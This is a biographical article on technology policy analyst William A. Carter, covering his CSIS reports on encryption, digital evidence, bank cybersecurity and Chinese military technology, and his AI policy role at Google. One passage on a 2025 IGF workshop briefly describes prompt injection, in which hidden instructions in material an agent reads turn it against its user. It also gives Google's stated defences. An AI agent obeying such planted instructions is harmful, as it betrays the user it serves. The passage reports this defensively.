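# William A. Carter: career and publications in technology policy

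## Career: finance, CSIS and Google

William A. Carter is an American technology policy analyst. He joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organization in Washington, in 2015 and rose from research associate to deputy director of the Technology Policy Program. At CSIS he wrote or co-wrote reports on encryption, digital evidence, bank cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI), and in January 2018 he testified to a House subcommittee about Chinese military technology. He later moved to Google, where he has led work on AI policy.

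### Finance

Carter graduated from New York University in 2010 with a B.A. in economics. Before CSIS, he was a financial analyst in Goldman Sachs's Investment Strategy Group. He also had internships at Caxton Associates, a hedge fund in New York, and at the Council on Foreign Relations. These facts come from the author note in a report he wrote at CSIS with Denise E. Zheng (September 2015). The note has no dates for the internships or for his start at Goldman Sachs, so his career between 2010 and 2015 is only roughly known.

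At the bank, he advised private and institutional clients on how to divide their money among types of asset over the short to medium term, and researched geopolitics and the world economy. Years later, the International Institute of Communications, in its profile *William Carter*, described the job as covering geopolitical risk and the technology and telecom sectors. The two accounts are compatible, but the 2015 note does not mention technology. Some later biographies describe him as "working" at the Council and at Caxton, but the 2015 note describes him more exactly as an intern.

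### CSIS and who pays for its work

David M. Abshire and Admiral Arleigh Burke founded CSIS, a bipartisan nonprofit, in 1962. It had about 220 full-time staff in Carter's early years there. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, has been its chief executive since 2000. CSIS takes no policy positions, so a report's conclusions are those of its authors.

CSIS names the outside sponsors of individual projects in the acknowledgments. The Smith Richardson Foundation and BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, supported Lewis, Zheng and Carter's *The Effect of Encryption on Lawful Access to Communications and Data* (2017). General donations fund other work, such as a privacy event in February 2020 for which CSIS credited "general support". Sponsors often have a commercial stake in the subject, as BSA's members did in encryption. This is a reason to check who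 funded a report, though it does not prove that the money shaped the findings.

### From research associate to deputy director

Carter joined CSIS in January 2015. By September he was a research associate in what was then the Strategic Technologies Program, and he and Zheng had published *Leveraging the Internet of Things for a More Efficient and Effective Military*. They interviewed 29 government and industry executives and subject experts about networked sensors and devices for the report. They concluded that the Pentagon had pioneered much of the underlying technology decades before, but was falling behind in using it and struggling to give its workforce the basic functions of a commercial smartphone.

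In the same year he led a table-top exercise on cyber-financial crises in Singapore for the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum of Southeast Asian countries and their partners. In a table-top exercise, participants talk through an imagined emergency. The source is his speaker biography for The Network Forum, a finance conference, which has no details of the scenario or the participants.

Carter received his first promotion within about five months of the September report. He was an associate fellow by February 2016, according to the program for CSIS's four-day course *Leadership in Times of Transition* (2016). He ran the course's cyber crisis simulation with James A. Lewis of CSIS and William Banks, interim dean of Syracuse University's law school. Participants acted out a meeting of the deputies committee, the senior officials just below cabinet rank, and presented their recommendations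 the next morning to a panel of former officials and deans playing the cabinet.

Lewis then directed the program, and Zheng was his deputy. Lewis had been a Foreign Service officer, an arms transfer negotiator, and rapporteur for a United Nations group of experts on information security. Zheng had worked on the staff of the Senate homeland security committee, for the software company CA Technologies, and as a contractor on Plan X, a cyber warfare program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA.

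On February 9, 2017, CSIS (2017) announced that Zheng was the new director of the Technology Policy Program, "formerly the Strategic Technologies Program." Lewis became a senior vice president and stayed in the program. That month's encryption report still listed Carter as an associate fellow, so for a time he worked under Zheng, with Lewis senior to both.

The arrangement lasted half a year at most. On August 9, 2017, Business Roundtable (2017), an association of chief executives, announced that it had hired Zheng as a vice president. Carter was deputy director and fellow by January 9, 2018, the date on the title page of *Chinese Advances in Emerging Technologies and their Implications for U.S. National Security* (2018), his testimony at a U.S. Congress hearing of the same title. By October 2018 Lewis was directing the program again. CSIS therefore promoted Carter between February 2017 and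 early January 2018. Judging from the dates, it most likely did so when Zheng left.

When CSIS (2023) named Lewis to its Pritzker Chair, it said he had directed the Strategic Technologies Program since 2002, which leaves out Zheng's months in charge. The 2017 announcement is better evidence because CSIS issued it at the time. The program was still called the Technology Policy Program in February 2020, but it was the Strategic Technologies Program again by April 2023. Matt Pearl, a former National Security Council official, succeeded Lewis as its director in January 2025 (CSIS, 2025).

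### Research areas and dialogues

Carter's listed subjects in 2016 and 2017 were data localization (laws that require companies to keep data inside a country), surveillance and privacy, cyber conflict and deterrence, financial sector cybersecurity, and encryption. They did not include AI, which is listed first in Lawfare's *William Carter*, an undated author page from his time as deputy director. The change fits the program's direction, since CSIS had said when it promoted Zheng that the program would expand into AI and self-driving vehicles. Carter also continued to work on encryption. In June 2018 he spoke on a panel about the freedom to encrypt, hosted by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) and the Fourth Amendment Advisory Committee, according to ITIF's page *William Carter*.

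He also took part in unofficial talks with other countries, known as Track 2 when only private experts attend and Track 1.5 when officials join them. His CSIS-era biographies mention Track 2 dialogues on cyber and technology policy with China, Russia and Australia. His later profile at the International Institute of Communications lists Track 1.5 dialogues on cyber and AI policy with those three countries, India and the European Union. He may have joined more meetings in between, or the later profile may apply the more official label to some of the same ones. Neither gives dates or describes his role. Lewis led the American side of a long-running Track 2 dialogue on cybersecurity with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing research institute. Carter's China talks may well have been part of it, but no published source names him as a participant.

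### Election security in 2018

Carter's work as deputy director is clearest in a project on the November 2018 midterm elections. At CSIS's *Press Briefing* (2018), on October 17, Lewis gave the overview and discussed Russia, China and Iran. Carter then presented research on what the states had done since Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election. On October 30 he opened the public launch, CSIS's *Securing Election Systems Against Cyber Attacks* (2018). It is unclear how much of the resulting Election Cybersecurity Scorecard he wrote, so it is safer to treat it as a CSIS project that he helped run and presented than as his own report.

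The team surveyed cybersecurity experts in CSIS's network and counted the security measures that states had paid for. Russia was the leading cyber threat to American elections for 81 percent of the experts, and China for 10 percent, according to The Hill's *Experts point to states improving election security ahead of midterms* (2018). Most worried more about influence campaigns and the theft of documents from candidates than about attacks on voting machines. The poll is weak evidence because it drew on the think tank's own contacts, though its results matched what Russia had done two years earlier.

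At the briefing, Carter said that more than $40 million had been set aside for new security measures before the 2018 vote and that 20 states were assessing and upgrading their systems. CSIS (2018) reported higher figures in the finished scorecard, with 40 states investing more than $75 million since 2016 and 26 states with assessments and upgrades. Federal and state governments had earmarked over $800 million in total, including money for 2020. Even so, the average state got a C-, and states with toss-up Senate races averaged an F.

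CSIS recommended a paper record of every vote that the voter can check, which 46 states had already committed to. It also recommended risk-limiting audits, in which officials compare a sample of paper ballots with the machine count, and more money from Congress. Congress had given the states more than $3 billion to modernize elections in 2002 but only $380 million for the security effort under way in 2018. Raytheon, a defense contractor with a cybersecurity business, paid for the project, and a senior director from that business sat on the launch panel. The call for more spending suited Raytheon, but the case for paper records and audits is much less open to suspicion of bias, because they let officials check a result whatever security product a state has bought.

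Carter thought campaigns were reporting more suspicious activity because they were more aware of it, and he doubted that attacks had become more frequent overall. He also argued that an election's credibility matters as much as an accurate count, so he wanted protection for campaigns and for the websites that publish results on election night, even though an attack on those sites cannot change any votes.

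### Google

Carter moved to Google sometime between 2019 and September 2022. CSIS reports carry his name until 2019, and *William Carter*, a speaker page from the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, lists him as a Google policy lead at its annual meetings on September 6 and 7, 2022. His author pages at Lawfare, ITIF and the law and security site Just Security (*William A. Carter*) are out of date and still list him as deputy director at CSIS.

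His title in 2022 was Global Policy Lead for Responsible AI, AI Governance and Regulation. According to the International Institute of Communications, he led Google's dealings with policymakers on AI governance and regulation, as well as its internal policies on responsible AI development. He was also a business member of an expert group on AI risk and accountability at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to the OECD's *William Carter*.

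He has since changed jobs within the company. SXSW London's undated profile, *William Carter*, lists him as AI Policy Lead for Google Knowledge and Information, where he brings developments in AI policy into the strategy for Google's main consumer products. It gives his previous post as Head of AI Policy for Government Affairs and Public Policy. The change moved him from the department that deals with governments to one that builds products. He was speaking publicly for Google in 2025, and nothing suggests that he has left, but his exact post at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

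CSIS now lists Carter as a former non-resident senior associate of its Wadhwani AI Center, which has been active since 2023 according to CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center*. If the listing is literally accurate, he kept an outside affiliation with CSIS while working for Google, but CSIS may instead have moved an older affiliation under the new center's name.

### Speaking for Google on AI agents

Carter's fullest public statement while at Google comes from a workshop on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user as well as answer questions. The workshop was part of the 2025 meeting of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations gathering on internet policy. He spoke as Google's representative, so his remarks reflect the company's views as much as his own. The record, IGF's *AI Agents Ensuring Responsible Deployment* (2025), consists of rough live captions, which are reliable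 for the general meaning of his remarks but less so for his exact words.

His main theme was user control. An agent that schedules meetings needs access to a calendar and perhaps to email, so the user should be able to decide in detail what data it can see and keep. The agent should hand the decision back to the user before any step that is costly or hard to reverse. For example, it may plan a holiday by itself but should ask before it books or pays. He also discussed prompt injection, in which a third party tries to turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. He said Google's answer was to train models to recognize such attacks and put the user's instructions first, and to have separate tools step in when an agent misbehaves.

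Carter was cautious about regulating agents. He argued that they are AI systems and that laws such as the European Union's AI Act already address many of the concerns they raise. He said governments should look for areas where agents need their own rules, but he didn't name any such rule. He also noted that cybersecurity systems commonly block automated visitors because they assume bots are malicious, and that legitimate agents look like bots. Websites will therefore need a way to distinguish legitimate agents from malicious bots, and agents will need a standard way to identify themselves.

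Other participants raised problems that user control does not resolve. Luciana Benotti, an AI researcher in Argentina, described an agent that high school teachers had built to advise students on degrees. It steered low-income students toward courses with lower tuition, although most Argentine universities charge none. A permission setting or confirmation prompt would not obviously catch this bias. Richard Wingfield, a consultant on technology and human rights, objected to Carter's picture of agents taking over household budgets and meal plans, saying that thinking about money and a child's health is an important part of life. Carter agreed that it is important, and said he wanted to spend his time deciding what his child should eat and leave the grocery list to the agent.

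An audience member from the accounting firm EY proposed voluntary audits of agents by outside parties, with published results. Carter called third-party assurance critically important. He added that good measurements for such audits were still being researched and that Google was investing in this work.

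## Studies of encryption, digital evidence and bank cybersecurity

In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help it open an encrypted iPhone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. The case ended without settling the issue, because the FBI hired an outside company to break into the phone. Officials kept warning that they were "going dark", their term for losing access to evidence as encryption spreads. In a February 2017 report, Carter, Lewis and Zheng tried to find out how often this happened and whether it justified new laws.

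### Encryption and police access

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Lewis and colleagues called encryption recoverable if a third party, such as the service provider, can also unlock the data and so can obey a warrant. Most businesses choose recoverable encryption because they could otherwise lose files whenever an employee left or forgot a password. With unrecoverable encryption, no third party can unlock the data without the user, even under a court order. Police mostly encounter unrecoverable encryption in messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, where only the people in the conversation hold the keys, and in phones with full disk encryption, which scrambles everything stored on the device.

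The report's best-known estimate is that 18 percent of the world's communications traffic was end-to-end encrypted. This estimate counts messages and excludes streaming video. Lewis and colleagues combined a market research firm's figure of about 108 trillion messages in 2016, including texts, emails and social media posts, with the share of messaging on apps that used end-to-end encryption.

The report forecast that the encrypted share of messages would rise from 18 percent to 22 percent by 2019. This forecast accounts only for the expected growth of instant messages from 50 to 63 percent of all messages. If the same proportion of instant messages stayed encrypted, that growth alone would raise the share to a little under 23 percent. The forecast is closer to a minimum, since apps were still adding encryption (WhatsApp had turned it on for everyone in April 2016). The body of the report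 makes this clear, but the executive summary gives 22 percent as a plain forecast.

Lewis and colleagues based the third estimate, that 47 percent of mobile devices in the United States had full disk encryption, on market shares. Apple had about 44 percent of the market, and they assumed that 95 percent of its devices had full disk encryption. Android had about 53 percent, and they assumed that 10 percent of its devices did. The same method gave 21 percent for the world, where Apple's share was much smaller. If every Apple and Android device adopted full disk encryption, about 99 percent of the world's smartphones could become inaccessible to police.

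These numbers describe how much data police would be unable to read if they wanted it. There was much less evidence of actual harm to investigations. Court statistics showed more than 14,500 wiretaps from 2012 to 2015. Investigators encountered encryption in 152 of them and failed to get past it in 30, or 0.2 percent of all wiretaps. Law enforcement officials called this misleading, because investigators often don't apply for a wiretap when they know that a suspect uses an app they can't read. The yearly figures are consistent with this objection. Investigators encountered encryption in 67 wiretaps in 2012 and failed to get past it in four, while in 2015 they encountered it in only 13 but failed in 11.

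The two figures for seized phones were harder to reconcile, and neither represents the whole country. An FBI official testified in April 2016 that the bureau could not get into about 120 of the more than 3,000 phones it had seized in six months, or roughly 4 percent. The Manhattan district attorney's office had 423 phones it could not open after two years, about 34 percent of those it had seized, in cases that included murders and sex crimes.

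Lewis and colleagues also reviewed public material on six major terrorist attacks, including those in Mumbai, Boston and Paris, and found none in which encryption was decisive. The Paris attackers, for example, relied on disposable phones.

### Three options and the case against a mandate

The report covers three broad responses and endorses none. The first is to leave the market alone, as the United States was already doing. Lewis and colleagues thought this could not last, because police there and elsewhere would keep pressing for access.

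Governments could instead restrict unrecoverable encryption, by banning it or by requiring companies to build in a means of access. Lewis and colleagues thought the political obstacles in the United States were insurmountable, and they worried that foreign customers would turn away from American products. They also doubted that restrictions would work. One survey had found 846 encryption products, 546 of them from outside the United States, and only about half of the foreign ones came from countries that required recoverability. Brazil had shut down WhatsApp and jailed company executives but still did not get the messages it wanted, because WhatsApp could not decrypt them. India had held sweeping legal powers over encryption since 2000 without using them. In 2015 it proposed rules to put those powers into practice, but withdrew the rules within days because of fierce opposition.

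The remaining option was to help police get evidence in other ways. They could hack a suspect's device under court supervision, or make more use of metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Lewis and colleagues saw fewer political difficulties here but acknowledged limits. Metadata can show that two people spoke around the time of a crime but not what they said, which is often what proves intent. Hacking could start an arms race between police and technology companies. The report is inconsistent about regional decryption labs. The executive summary lists them among the alternatives to restriction, but a later chapter concludes that they probably wouldn't help much, since universities and research centers could not keep up with the technology industry.

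A later Canadian case shows how hacking can help police. *Lawful Access Challenges*, a report by Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), describes how the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) installed surveillance tools on a terrorism suspect's devices and found text messages and plans for a pressure cooker bomb. The RCMP made an arrest in January 2019, and a guilty plea to four terrorism offenses followed. The RCMP said it succeeded partly because it already had a tool for that make and model of phone. Police do not always have such a tool, which is the main weakness of hacking as an investigative method.

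Lewis and colleagues concluded that the risk to public safety did not justify restrictions or design mandates, though they admitted that data on thwarted cases were "partial and incomplete". The two statements are compatible if the argument is that a mandate would be costly and hard to enforce, so its supporters should first demonstrate serious harm, and they had not. That argument is reasonable, but the report also makes the stronger claim that encryption affected only a small percentage of cases. The evidence does not support this claim for the country as a whole, and the Manhattan figure is evidence against it.

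The FBI had told lawmakers and the public that it could not open nearly 7,800 devices in its 2017 investigations. In May 2018 the Washington Post found that the true number was between 1,000 and 2,000, according to a summary by Engine, a policy group for technology startups. The FBI blamed programming errors. It drew on three databases and could count the same phone several times. An internal FBI estimate that month was 1,200 devices.

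The correction helps the case against a mandate, since the FBI had made the problem look several times larger than it was. But the problem may still have been growing. The 2016 testimony cited about 120 locked phones in six months, or 240 a year. If the two counts are comparable, 1,200 is five times as many. Lewis and colleagues had warned that the situation could get worse quickly, and had asked for better data for this reason.

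BSA, the software trade group that helped pay for the report, does not seem to have dictated its findings. The main conclusion suited BSA, but other parts did not. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the risk surveillance fears posed to American companies' foreign markets was overstated. They also rejected the claim that limiting unrecoverable encryption would do unacceptable damage to cybersecurity, pointing out that intelligence agencies and large corporations protect their secrets with recoverable encryption.

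The dispute was still open in 2025 and 2026. Canadian police and intelligence officials told the parliamentarians' committee that encryption had made traditional interception less useful and hampered investigations of terrorism, espionage and organized crime.

### Digital evidence beyond encryption

Carter's next project began as a follow-on to the encryption report, according to CSIS's *Measuring Law Enforcement's Capacity to Leverage Digital Evidence*. He and Jennifer Daskal, a law professor at American University, published the resulting report, CSIS's *Low-Hanging Fruit*, in July 2018. They deliberately left out encryption, and the title refers to the problems they wanted to find, which police, companies and privacy advocates could agree to fix while the argument over encryption went on.

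Over about a year, Carter and Daskal interviewed federal, state and local law enforcement officials, attorneys, service providers and civil society groups. They also commissioned a survey of law enforcement officers across the country. They presented the results in *Low-Hanging Fruit*, an article for Just Security, but neither the article nor CSIS's summary reports how many officers responded or how the survey reached them. It is therefore safest to treat the percentages as a rough ranking of problems.

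Thirty percent of respondents had the most trouble working out which company held the data they needed, and 25 percent had the most trouble getting it from the company once they knew. Only 19 percent named access to data on a device, the problem in the Apple case, according to MSSP Alert, a trade publication for security firms. Some press coverage, such as Fortune's *Police Are Increasingly Asking Tech Companies for Digital Evidence on Mobile Phones* (2018), reported the 30 and 25 percent as the shares of respondents who had these difficulties at all. Carter and Daskal described these difficulties as the biggest problem for more than half of respondents, so the share who sometimes had each one could be much higher.

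Nearly one officer in five ranked locked devices first, and the leading answer was only modestly ahead, at 25 percent to 19, so the result does not make locked devices a minor issue. The ranking also cannot show which obstacle does the most damage in serious cases. The survey supports the narrower point that Washington was giving most of its attention to a problem that most officers did not rank first.

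Carter and Daskal found that difficulties with digital evidence affected more than a third of cases. They attributed much of the friction to police not knowing what data companies keep. An investigator may therefore ask for "any and all data" on an account. The company objects that the request is too broad, and the investigator concludes that the company is being obstructive. In partial defense of the police, Carter and Daskal reported that asking for everything can be appropriate if the request covers one account and a set period. Officers also complained of long delays and of having to guess the "magic words" that would get a company to cooperate.

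According to the companies' own figures, law enforcement agencies sent six large technology companies, including Google, Facebook and Apple, more than 130,000 requests in 2017, and the companies granted about 80 percent. Adding Verizon, AT&T and Comcast brings the total to over 660,000. Techdirt's *New Report Says The Feds' Focus On Device Encryption Is Holding Local* (2018) explained that the refusal rate had stayed near 20 percent while requests multiplied. Police were therefore getting more refusals every year, although the companies were no stricter than before.

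Officers received little training in digital evidence, especially at the local level, where police handle most criminal investigations. Local officers averaged 10 hours a year, state officers 13 and federal officers 16. Only 45 percent of the local agencies in the survey had adequate resources for this work. The main federal body for helping them, the National Domestic Communications Assistance Center, had a budget of $11.4 million to track companies' products and policies, develop and share technical tools, and train officers.

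Carter and Daskal argued that more money for each department would not solve this, because the country has thousands of law enforcement agencies and most will never have a full set of experts. They thought it more practical to teach officers to recognize when they need help and to give them one place to find it. They therefore proposed a National Digital Evidence Office to set national policy, work with companies and watch over privacy and civil liberties. The existing assistance center, or something like it, would become the office's training and technical arm. Congress would authorize the office and the Justice Department would house it, according to Internet Governance Lab's *Faculty Fellow Jennifer Daskal Co-Authors New Report on Law Enforcement Access*. Carter and Daskal also wanted companies to publish up-to-date guides to the data they hold. They recommended training for judges, who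 decide whether a request is lawful and narrow enough, and for defense lawyers, who need to be able to examine the evidence against their clients.

Former officials from the CIA, the FBI and the Justice Department endorsed the report. The most detailed praise came from David Kris, a former assistant attorney general for national security at the Justice Department. Kris (2018), in *Sound Recommendations on Digital Evidence and Law Enforcement*, called the report "terrific" and its approach to the new office "very sound". He disclosed that his consulting firm advised technology companies and told readers to take that into account. His review does not mention that he was also on the panel at the report's launch that same morning, according to the program for CSIS's *Low Hanging Fruit* (2018). The panel also included a Manhattan prosecutor and people from Apple and Oath, Verizon's media unit.

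Law enforcement officials sometimes fear that attention to other kinds of digital evidence will reduce the pressure to address encryption. Kris thought they could safely support this report because Carter and Daskal had explicitly disclaimed any such aim. A Techdirt article the same day suggests that the fear had some basis, since it used the findings to argue that worrying about encryption was a waste of time until police had learned to use what was already available. Techdirt also warned that broad requests collect data about people who are not suspects and who have almost no recourse, a problem that better training would only partly fix.

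A House bill introduced the next year, the Technology in Criminal Justice Act of 2019, would have created an office in the Justice Department to help state and local police with digital evidence, but it did not become law. The bill closely resembles Carter and Daskal's proposal for a national office, though that alone does not prove that its sponsors got the idea from them.

In Europe, too, police still face significant barriers to locating and obtaining digital evidence, much of it held by technology companies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Digital Evidence in Europe*. The report was written shortly before new European Union rules on electronic evidence were due to take effect.

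### Threats to banks

Between the two policing reports, Carter returned to the industry where he had started. *Forces Shaping the Cyber Threat Landscape for Financial Institutions* (Carter, 2017) examines why criminals who attack banks change their methods. Carter wrote it alone for the SWIFT Institute, which belongs to the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The subject was pressing for SWIFT because thieves had tried to steal $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. The institute did not editorially review the paper, and the views are Carter's.

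Carter reviewed data on financial cybercrime and several well-known attacks, and interviewed bank executives, regulators, police and security experts from around the world. He explains criminals' behavior in roughly economic terms. They respond to what they can reach, what they can earn and how well their targets defend themselves, and they move to something else when one of these changes.

Credit card fraud is his clearest example. Criminals had stolen so much card data from shops' payment terminals that they flooded the black market and prices collapsed. Sellers of stolen cards began offering loyalty programs and round-the-clock customer service to compete. Meanwhile, American banks introduced chip cards and got faster at blocking stolen cards, and retailers improved their security. The crime now paid less and was harder to commit. Development of malware for payment terminals in the United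 States fell by nearly 90 percent in 2016, and card thieves moved almost entirely to purchases that don't require presenting the card.

Carter argued that criminals made up some of the lost income through fraud against businesses. In a business email compromise, the fraudster poses as the boss and emails an employee an order to transfer money. The bank can do little about it, because an authorized employee submits the payment in the normal way. By the FBI's count, criminals had stolen more than $5 billion this way. Other criminals targeted phones, as almost half of bank customers were using mobile banking. The security company Kaspersky found that mobile malware attacks had more than tripled in 2016.

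The timing fits Carter's account, but it doesn't prove that the same criminals moved from one crime to the other. Email fraud and phone malware could well have grown without chip cards, since email and phones offered easy new targets. Several of the figures also come from companies that sell security products, including Kaspersky, McAfee and SonicWall, which gain when threats look large.

Carter saw a similar shift in attacks on the banks themselves. As stolen card data lost value, organized groups turned to a few very large thefts from banks' core networks. They might flood a bank's systems with traffic to distract its staff while they made thousands of fraudulent transactions, then cover their tracks with ransomware, which locks the victim's files. The number of capable attackers was also growing. More than 30 additional countries were investing in offensive cyber capabilities, governments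 had been caught hacking for money for the first time, and ordinary criminals could buy advanced tools or hire someone to use them.

His recommendations follow from the idea that attackers go where defenses are weakest. Financial institutions worldwide raised their security spending by 67 percent between 2013 and 2016, yet by some surveys the number of incidents stayed about the same. The most sophisticated groups were breaking into small banks to rob large ones through the connections between them. Carter therefore urged the industry's leaders to strengthen their smaller partners, particularly in emerging markets, and to support the police there. He also wanted banks to help secure the cheap phones and internet-connected devices outside their networks, from which a growing share of attacks came.

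## Testimony to Congress on Chinese military technology, 2018

On January 9, 2018, Carter testified to the House Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. The committee published the official transcript as *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019). The other witnesses were Dean Cheng, a China specialist at the Heritage Foundation, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. All three thought China had moved beyond copying foreign technology and was developing its own. They disagreed more about how to respond, especially to Chinese investment.

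House rules require witnesses to disclose related government funding. CSIS's form listed about $825,000 from the Defense Department for a 2015 study of the Pacific region, about $284,000 from the State Department for a workshop on cyber issues, and $20,000 from Japan's trade promotion agency. The Defense Department had an interest in the subject, but Carter spent much of his testimony criticizing how it buys technology.

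### China's offset strategy

An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's military advantage by leading in a new technology. Carter described two American examples from the Cold War. In the 1950s the United States strengthened its nuclear deterrent to counter the Soviet Union's superior conventional forces. In the 1970s it developed precision munitions, stealth, and satellites for intelligence and communications. The Pentagon announced a third offset in 2014, based on technologies including AI, robotics and quantum computing. Carter expected this one to be harder. He thought the earlier offsets had worked because the Soviet Union didn't know it was in a race, whereas China was already investing in the same technologies to overcome America's conventional superiority.

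The United States had more and better aircraft carriers, tanks and missiles than China, but many of them would work badly or not at all without data and communications. Carter quoted a Chinese military saying, "No satellites, no fight." China had tested ground-launched anti-satellite weapons, directed-energy weapons, jamming, and satellites that can disable other satellites. In 2015 it put its cyber, space and electronic warfare units into a single Strategic Support Force. Cheng said no other military had combined these forces, and he thought the reorganization might prove as important as any new weapon.

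Carter did not think the United States and China were in a "cyber war", since both sides spied on each other's networks every day and neither wanted an all-out conflict. He was more worried that the spying could make an attack possible. Chinese officers used it to find weaknesses they could exploit later, and they thought cyberattacks worked best as a first strike, because the victim would soon repair its defenses. If they ever became confident that they could cripple American forces for long enough to gain a decisive advantage, they might attack first. China's technology therefore only had to be good enough to disable America's, even if it was worse in every field Carter mentioned.

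His first priority was therefore resilience, the ability to keep fighting after such an attack. He wanted troops to train without data or networks, and he wanted every new weapons system to work at a basic level without satellites. He said the military should secure its supply of computer chips and find better ways to test them. He also wanted it to rely less on a few sophisticated satellites and more on large groups of small, cheap ones that it could replace quickly, backed up by commercial and allied satellites and by systems on the ground. Carter said these ideas were not new and that the government needed to get serious about carrying them out.

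Representative Austin Scott suggested that the Pentagon was instead becoming more dependent on space. Carter agreed, saying that officials recognized the danger but were reluctant to give up the impressive capabilities satellites provided, and that the wars they were fighting did not threaten satellites. Scott then complained about plans to retire aircraft that were useful in current wars in favor of systems for a war that might never happen. A similar objection applies to Carter's plan, which would spend money and training time on a conflict that might not come. He gave no cost estimates, so it is hard to judge whether the protection would be worth the cost.

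### Research, procurement and data

Carter argued that resilience would not be enough in the long term, because China also wanted to lead the commercial industries that produce military technology. He called for a national strategy but did not want to copy China's central planning. A Chinese state fund had put more than $20 billion into computer chips, and the Chinese chip industry's revenue had grown by almost 20 percent in 2017, compared with 3.4 percent in the rest of the world. But he thought such planning also wasted resources and distorted markets.

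Carter wanted the American government to pay for basic research that might take 20 or 30 years to produce results, since companies have little reason to fund it. His main example was quantum computing, which could break much of the encryption in use. He said researchers had told him they struggled to find money at home and were considering Chinese offers. He thought China might already be ahead in quantum technology, though he suspected it exaggerated some of its advances. He acknowledged that some experts doubted quantum computers would ever work at scale. This uncertainty supports his case for public funding, because it is one reason private investors stay away, but it also means the money might produce nothing.

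Most new technology with military uses now came from private companies, so Carter thought the Pentagon had to get better at buying it. It already had a small unit in Silicon Valley, Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), that could bypass the usual contracting process. He wanted methods like DIUx's to become normal, even if this led to some failures. He also opposed strict controls on commercial products that might have military uses, because companies avoided working with the Pentagon to protect their freedom to sell abroad. He thought the military could no longer expect to have the best technology to itself and would have to adapt faster than its opponents.

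His last long-term concern was data, which AI systems need for training. One forecast put China's share of the world's data at 30 percent by 2030. Carter replied that American companies had a head start on the other 70 percent, since Facebook alone had more than 2 billion users worldwide, far more than China's population. He therefore wanted trade agreements that protected the free flow of data, and opposed data localization laws. He acknowledged that some privacy concerns were legitimate, but described the European Union's main privacy law as targeting American companies' ability to compete, and offered no evidence. He also did not show how useful data from social media and email would be for military AI.

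### Comparing government spending on AI

In his best-known comparison of public spending on AI, Carter said two Chinese cities, Xiangtan and Tianjin, had pledged a total of $7 billion, while the U.S. government had invested $1.1 billion in AI research and development in 2015. The Trump administration had also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's AI research funding by 10 percent.

At the hearing, Representative Jim Langevin asked whether the two figures were comparable. Carter said the comparison was "not strictly apples to apples" but that direct federal funding was still tiny. The mismatch is serious because the Chinese figure is a promise with no stated period and covers AI projects in general, while the American figure is one year's actual investment in research and development.

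In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) later tried to estimate what China really spent on AI. They worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They started with the Chinese finance ministry's totals for research and development and used descriptions of grants and other publicly funded projects to estimate AI's share. China does not publish its military research budget, so they roughly estimated it and assumed that AI's share was similar.

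The paper concluded that China's central and local governments probably spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018, and at most close to $10 billion. It expressed low to moderate confidence in this estimate, but higher confidence that the total was below the tens of billions some had suggested. The estimated total was on the same order of magnitude as planned U.S. government spending for fiscal year 2020. The $7 billion pledged by two cities was therefore comparable to a year of AI research spending by all levels of government in China.

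One reason for the gap is that Chinese governments often support industry through guidance funds, a kind of state-backed venture capital. A government promises some money and expects private investors to add much more, but they often don't. By late 2018 these funds had raised no more than about a third of their announced targets, and most planned to spend the money over up to ten years. Much of it went to established companies or to infrastructure such as industrial parks. If the two cities' pledges worked the same way, actual research spending was probably far below $7 billion. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019), in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, also found it unclear how much of the announced money China was spending and who was providing it.

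Carter's comparison therefore did not show that China was outspending the U.S. government several times over. It also gave weak support to his call for more basic research, because Acharya and Arnold found that most of China's AI money probably went to applied work. His argument that companies neglect long-term research is stronger and does not depend on what China spends.

Later estimates are more favorable to Carter. According to a CSET study described in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have edge over US artificial intelligence*, China's military could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more. The security company Recorded Future judged in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* that by early 2025 Chinese government funding for AI likely exceeded American public funding, while private investment was far larger in the United States. Carter had told Langevin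 that the private sector was a huge American advantage. Scharre went further and doubted that more government money was the answer, since Washington could never match Google and Facebook. He thought it was harder to get their technology into military use.

### Chinese investment and students

Carter opposed efforts to shut out Chinese students and investors. If China wanted to send its best students to American universities and put billions of dollars into American startups, he wrote, "so much the better for us." He argued that the government should try to keep those students in the United States after graduation so that they would build their companies there.

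He also had practical objections to restricting investment. Disguising where money comes from is easier than investigating it. Thousands of startups look for funding each year, and nobody can predict which of their products will have military uses. China also had other ways to acquire technology, and restrictions might lead it to rely more on espionage and invest more at home.

He was responding to a report from DIUx, the Pentagon unit whose buying methods he admired. In the public edition, *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, Brown and Singh (2018) found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 percent of all American venture capital deals from 2015 to 2017. These figures count deals, so China's share of the money may have been quite different. The investors favored AI, robotics, self-driving vehicles and other technologies that the Pentagon wanted for its third offset. Brown and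 Singh feared that if China got access to these technologies at the same time as the United States, America could lose its military lead and even help China take it. They also listed American universities as a route for technology transfer, since Chinese citizens made up a quarter of their graduate students in science and engineering.

Brown and Singh agreed with Carter that investment was only one of China's many routes to technology. They saw this as a reason for a broader defense, while Carter thought closing one route would achieve little. Neither side showed how much military technology China had gained through small stakes in startups, which would be the most useful evidence for settling the dispute.

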